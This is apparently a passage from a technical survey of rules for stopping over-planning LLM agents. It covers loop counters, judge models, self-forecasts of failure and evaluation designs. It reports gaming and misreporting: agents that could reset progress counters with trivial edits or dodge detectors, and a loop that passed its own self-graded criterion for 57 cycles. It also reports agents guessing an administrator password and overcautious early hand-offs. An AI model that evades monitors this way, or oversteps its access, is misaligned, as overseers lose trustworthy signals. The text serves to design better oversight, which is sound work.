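A detector of this kind checks whether the agent has changed anything, regardless of how good its text sounds. The harness in *Research-Native by Construction* keeps two counters. The first counts turns that repeat the previous turn's text and tool calls exactly and make no durable change. The harness warns the agent at a count of three and ends the run at six. The second counts every turn without a durable change. It triggers a notice every fifteen turns but never ends the run, because agents can have good reasons to spend a long time reading or waiting for a job.

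This design accepts stopping some agents late in order to avoid stopping others early. An over-planning agent usually rewords its plan, so it wouldn't trigger the first counter, and the second counter only produces notices. The agent can also reset both counters by changing the project workspace or a shared whiteboard, because the system treats any such change as durable. An agent that saves a slightly better plan there every few turns would appear to be making progress.

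*Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) uses a narrower signal. Its detector looks for repeated failures and for rereading the same material without an edit, then tells the model to take a different action. The check uses no model tokens. Reading new files doesn't trigger it, so it is less likely to interrupt useful research, but an agent could avoid it by opening one irrelevant new file after another.

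Other systems add a model's judgement. In *TokenEconomizer* (2026), a fixed rule flags a suspicious run, and a judge model then reads a digest with running counts and the last 24 actions. The judge is instructed to let the agent continue if there is any sign of progress, such as "exploring new hypotheses". This protects agents working on hard bugs, but also an agent that proposes a new hypothesis on every turn and never tests one.

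*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes an autonomous agent loop that worked on a live web service for about six weeks. The loop judged its own work and counted a cycle as complete if it produced a new way of analyzing the situation. All 57 cycles it evaluated passed, while sign-ups, payments, visits and every other outside measure were zero or flat. The loop recognized that it was stagnating, but that observation could itself count as a new analysis. When an outside check on real results replaced this criterion, the next cycles turned from analysis to shipping changes.

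This is one uncontrolled case, and it appears in the paper only as motivation for the experiments. It still fits the Goodhart explanation better than most developers' logs do, because the loop had an explicit target that more analysis could satisfy. It also suggests that a stopping rule should rely on a signal from outside the agent's own text.

Even outside signals may be of little use early in a run. Srinivasan and colleagues looked at runs after 20,000 tokens, when 88 per cent of those in their main dataset had run a test command and 33 per cent had edited code. They trained models on counts of files inspected, repeated commands, errors, edits and tests, and on the text itself. Among attempts at the same task, the models distinguished successes from failures no better than chance. The early signals mostly showed which tasks were hard. So a rule that ends every run without an edit by 20,000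 tokens would probably cut off runs on hard tasks without identifying the attempts that will fail. The researchers didn't test a milder rule that prompts those agents to start editing, which might help even if the signal can't predict which runs will fail.

### Estimating the value of another step

The value rule ends planning when the next step would use more of the budget than its expected gain justifies. A controller can apply this rule with an explicit formula. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (2026) scores three options at each point: search again, break the question into parts, or answer. The score is based on features of the trajectory, fixed coefficients and the resources each action would use, given the remaining budget. The controller then instructs the agent to take the action it chose.

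The rule stops too late if it overestimates the gain from planning. It stops too early if a step helps only in combination with a later one, the known weakness of looking one step ahead. The size of the loss varies greatly. Jain and Vedam show that the expected loss from a rule is the chance of each wrong decision multiplied by the difference between the two options. In the worked example with a penalty for each step, a fourth planning step loses only 0.007 of a solved task, but under the 100,000-token cap, an eighth step loses the whole task. A rough estimate is therefore good enough near the best stopping point, as long as it never lets the agent spend the implementation reserve.

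If the model itself applies the rule, errors are most likely to come from its forecasts. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) offered models contracts that paid off only if they completed a task. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own stated chances of success, so a model that overrates its chances will make the wrong choice even if it reasons correctly from them. A separate model doesn't necessarily do better. The best of Ramp's controllers was right only two-thirds of the time. *Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (2026) gave a decision model four options for a working agent (continue, investigate, recover or abandon) and reports that such controllers raised costs without improving success.

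An agent can keep the estimated value high by always having another open question. A planner asked to list missing evidence can add an item after each search, and the list then seems to justify another search. *Inference-Time Budget Control* guards against this by telling the agent to update its plan only when new evidence changes what remains uncertain, but the agent still decides whether that has happened.

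### The model's own forecast

An agent could also end its planning, or the run, when it predicts that it can no longer finish. Lin and colleagues tested in *BAGEN* whether models can make that prediction. They used GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B in four environments:

- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, with a limit of 2,500 tokens
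- Search-R1, which requires several searches to answer a question, with a limit of 3,500 tokens
- SWE-bench, with a limit of 160 turns
- Warehouse, a simulated supply business with limits on time, storage and spending.

Each model first did the tasks without a budget constraint, 128 times in each environment and 64 times on SWE-bench. The researchers then replayed each run. At each turn, they showed the same model the history and its usage so far, and asked it either to give a range for the budget it still needed or to answer "impossible". They compared the answers with what had happened in the run.

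In all 20 pairings of model and environment, the models more often underestimated than overestimated how much more budget they would need. In failed runs, they still called the task feasible more than 70 per cent of the time after using 60 per cent of the budget. That rate fell sharply only in the last fifth of the budget. A forecast of failure this late can save some tokens, but by then the run has usually used up the budget reserved for implementation.

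Task success correlated only weakly with forecast quality (about 0.35). On SWE-bench, the actual remaining cost of successful runs fell inside the predicted range between 6.5 and 44.3 per cent of the time, depending on the model. An agent that used its own range to decide when to start implementing would therefore often start too late. The researchers ran the models with little or no extended reasoning, so higher settings might improve the forecasts.

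#### The trade for 100 runs

Lin and colleagues also calculated that if the harness ended each run at the first "impossible", it would save 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens in failed runs and lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. They report the token savings for each model but give only a range for the drop in success rate.

The table scales the results for two of the models to 100 runs with the same mix of environments. Savings are given as a number of average runs, assuming that failed runs cost as much as successful ones.

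| | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.2 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that fail without the rule | 38 | 48 |
| Failed runs that the rule stops | 14 | 28 |
| Tokens saved in failed runs | 28.2% | 64.1% |
| The same saving, in average runs | 10.6 | 30.8 |
| Successful runs lost | 1.6 to 4.2 | 3.8 to 4.2 |
| Average runs saved per success lost | 2.5 to 6.6 | 7.3 to 8.1 |

The range for GPT-5.2 is narrower because it gave 183 false alarms, 176 in Warehouse and seven in Sokoban. Each Warehouse run had at most 11 forecasts, so the 176 must have come from at least 16 runs. The seven in Sokoban came from at least one more, so at least 17 of the model's 448 runs (3.8 per cent) had a false alarm.

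The trade looks good for an operator with a queue of other tasks. If the operator spends the saved tokens on 10.6 new runs of Claude Opus 4.7, and these succeed at the model's usual rate of 62 per cent, the operator gains 6.6 solved tasks and loses at most 4.2. An operator with no other tasks only saves money, so the rule is worthwhile with Opus only if a solved task is worth less than 2.5 to 6.6 times the cost of a run. Many coding tasks are probably worth more than that.

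The real savings would also be smaller, because the calculation doesn't include the tokens used to ask the model for a forecast on every turn. The total depends heavily on Warehouse, where the researchers made half the runs fail by setting targets or limits that those runs couldn't meet. The rule saved 42 to 91 per cent of the tokens in failed Warehouse runs, 7 to 51 per cent on SWE-bench, and nothing on Search-R1 for three of the five models.

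The reported false-alarm rate of 2.2 to 6.6 per cent is probably too low. Lin and colleagues define it as a share of forecasts made during successful runs, but the Warehouse total of 1,280 forecasts per model seems to cover all 128 runs, including the half that failed. If so, the true rate there is about twice what they report, and about 27 per cent for GPT-5.2. On SWE-bench, no model gave a false alarm in its 512 sampled forecasts. That is encouraging for coding agents, though each model had only 18 to 40 failed runs to detect.

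#### What training improved

Lin and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make these forecasts in a simpler version of Sokoban. After supervised training on correct answers, it classified about 90 per cent of runs correctly as feasible or impossible, up from 25.5 per cent. Always answering "impossible" would have scored 50 per cent on this balanced test, so the untrained model's main problem was probably the format of its answers.

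Estimating how much more budget a task needed was harder. Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, raised the share of predicted ranges that contained the true value from 10.5 to 47 per cent. Training on wider ranges raised it above 90 per cent, but the midpoint of a typical range was then off by more than the true value. On SWE-bench, the trained model judged feasibility correctly only 28.9 per cent of the time, and none of its ranges contained the true value. Trained models kept only 17 to 36 per cent of the reward when moved to a different environment.

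Reinforcement learning without the supervised stage led the model to answer "impossible" every time. If a forecasting rule gives an agent credit for predicting its failures, the agent could satisfy it the same way, by giving up on every task. An agent could also avoid ever having to stop by always calling the task feasible.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained agents on household tasks to match their stated confidence to the final outcome. The average gap between confidence and success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the success rate didn't drop. From the first step, the trained agents could tell which tasks they would fail. They were less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, as in Srinivasan and colleagues' much larger study. This limits how much forecasts can help with over-planning, because an agent over-plans on tasks it could have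 solved by ending the planning earlier, and a forecast that identifies hopeless tasks would miss those runs.

### Agents that have enough to stop and carry on

Two studies measured how long agents continue after they could have stopped. Cim and colleagues used the point where the code first passed the benchmark's hidden tests. Chen and colleagues used the point where the agent's own tool results showed that it couldn't finish without outside help, which they call the evidence-action gap. Neither study measured when an agent has planned enough.

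Cim and colleagues calculated that a perfect stopping rule, which ends each solved run at its first correct version, would typically remove 35 to 60 per cent of the steps without losing a solved task. For Claude Haiku 5.5, it would remove 54 per cent. After the first correct version, the agents checked their work and spent 15 to 29 per cent of the extra steps exploring the code. They rarely edited the source again, except for Seed-OSS on SWE-bench Pro, where 19 per cent of the extra steps were edits.

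No agent could apply that rule, because it can't see the hidden tests. Planning has the same problem, since an agent may have the right diagnosis for many steps before it has reason to trust it. The planning equivalent of the first correct version would be the first step at which an agent told to start implementing would usually succeed. Nobody seems to have measured where that step falls, although replays like Shen and colleagues' could be used to find it.

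Chen and colleagues injected twelve kinds of fault, such as a read-only source folder or a missing library, into 102 repair tasks that were otherwise solvable. In the tasks that needed outside help, agents had enough evidence to recognize this after 7.5 steps on average. They then made 39 more tool calls, and only a fifth of the runs ended within ten steps of that point.

The researchers then gave agents a tool for handing the task to a person, along with instructions on when to use it. The number of calls agents made after they had the evidence fell from 38.9 to 17.5, and the share of runs that hit a limit fell from 34.0 to 6.7 per cent. The share in which the agent tried something unsafe after it had the evidence, such as guessing an administrator's password, fell from 3.89 to 0.68 per cent. Before this change, agents could end a run honestly by reporting that they hadn't verified their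 work, so they mostly lacked a clear alternative to continuing, not information about the fault. Because the researchers added the tool and the instructions together, the study can't show which of them helped.

One model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rarely used the tool, so the researchers added a monitor to the harness that watched for patterns in the tool results, such as a denied edit followed by a refused attempt to change the file's permissions. When it found one, the monitor reminded the agent to review what work was still possible and offered a partly completed request for help. The share of blocked runs in which the agent asked for help rose from 16.3 to 42.5 per cent. The researchers repaired the environment after each accepted request, and the solve rate on these tasks rose from 7.6 to 21.8 per cent. On tasks with no fault, the solve rate stayed about the same (50.3 against 49.0 per cent).

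These results suggest that a message from the harness can change what an agent does. The token counters that had no effect in Ramp's and Nabi and colleagues' tests only gave the agent a number, while Chen and colleagues' monitor responded to specific events and suggested a next step. For planning, a similar message could list the files the agent has already read twice, state how many tokens to keep for implementation, and tell the agent to make the edit it thinks most likely to work. This is untested, and I would expect a smaller effect, because a denied write is a much clearer sign that the agent should change course than a plan that seems good enough.

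Giving agents an easier way to stop also made a few of them stop too soon. In ten runs with the new tool, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent asked for help with a temporary fault that would have cleared if it had tried again, and submitted no code. Terra's solve rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1 to 63.7 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Checking for hasty work

An operator who adds a rule for ending the planning phase should expect fewer runs to end with nothing built. This doesn't necessarily mean that more tasks are solved, since an agent can submit a bad result instead of an empty one. The operator should run the same tasks with and without the rule, check the results with an independent test, and count how many runs solved the task, ended with a wrong result, or built nothing.

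| Nothing built | Wrong result | Solved | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | About the same | Rises | The rule reduced over-planning |
| Falls | Rises by as much | About the same | Hasty work replaced over-planning |
| Falls | Rises by more | Falls | The rule also interrupts useful planning |
| About the same | About the same | About the same | The rule rarely triggers, or agents get around it |

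Suppose 60 of 100 runs solve the task, 30 end with a wrong result and 10 build nothing. With the rule, only 2 build nothing. The rule worked if 68 runs solve the task, but if 38 end with a wrong result, it has only changed how runs fail. That may be worse, because somebody has to review a wrong patch and might accept it, whereas an empty result is easy to spot.

The average can hide damage to hard tasks. The operator should report separately on the tasks where successful runs normally read the longest before editing, since a rule is most likely to interrupt useful planning there. The test should also include tasks that agents already handled well, as Chen and colleagues did with tasks that had no faults. If the solve rate on those tasks falls, the rule is stopping agents that didn't need to be stopped.

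A random version of the rule makes a useful control. Srinivasan and colleagues compared their learned restarts with random restarts of the same share of runs. The learned version solved up to 1.98 percentage points more tasks, but almost all of the gain came from leaving easy tasks alone rather than from spotting bad attempts. Both versions did worse than not restarting at all. An operator can run a similar test by sending the rule's message equally often at random moments and leaving some runs untouched. If the random version works as well, the rule's signal adds nothing.

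Small tests are easy to misread. Jain and Vedam ran agents 194 times on 19 tasks from one Python project. Restarting after 16 calls seemed to help one model by 2.29 points, but the whole gain came from a single failed run. For a second model, restarting lowered the success rate by 42.29 points. None of the 103 comparisons they checked met their standard for choosing between restarting and continuing.

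Testing whether a rule raises the solve rate from 50 to 55 per cent takes nearly 1,600 independent runs in each group, for a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Pairing the runs by task reduces that number because it controls for differences in difficulty between tasks. An operator who can't do that many runs can still read the ones where the rule triggered and check whether the agent's next edit used what it had learned while planning or only satisfied the rule.
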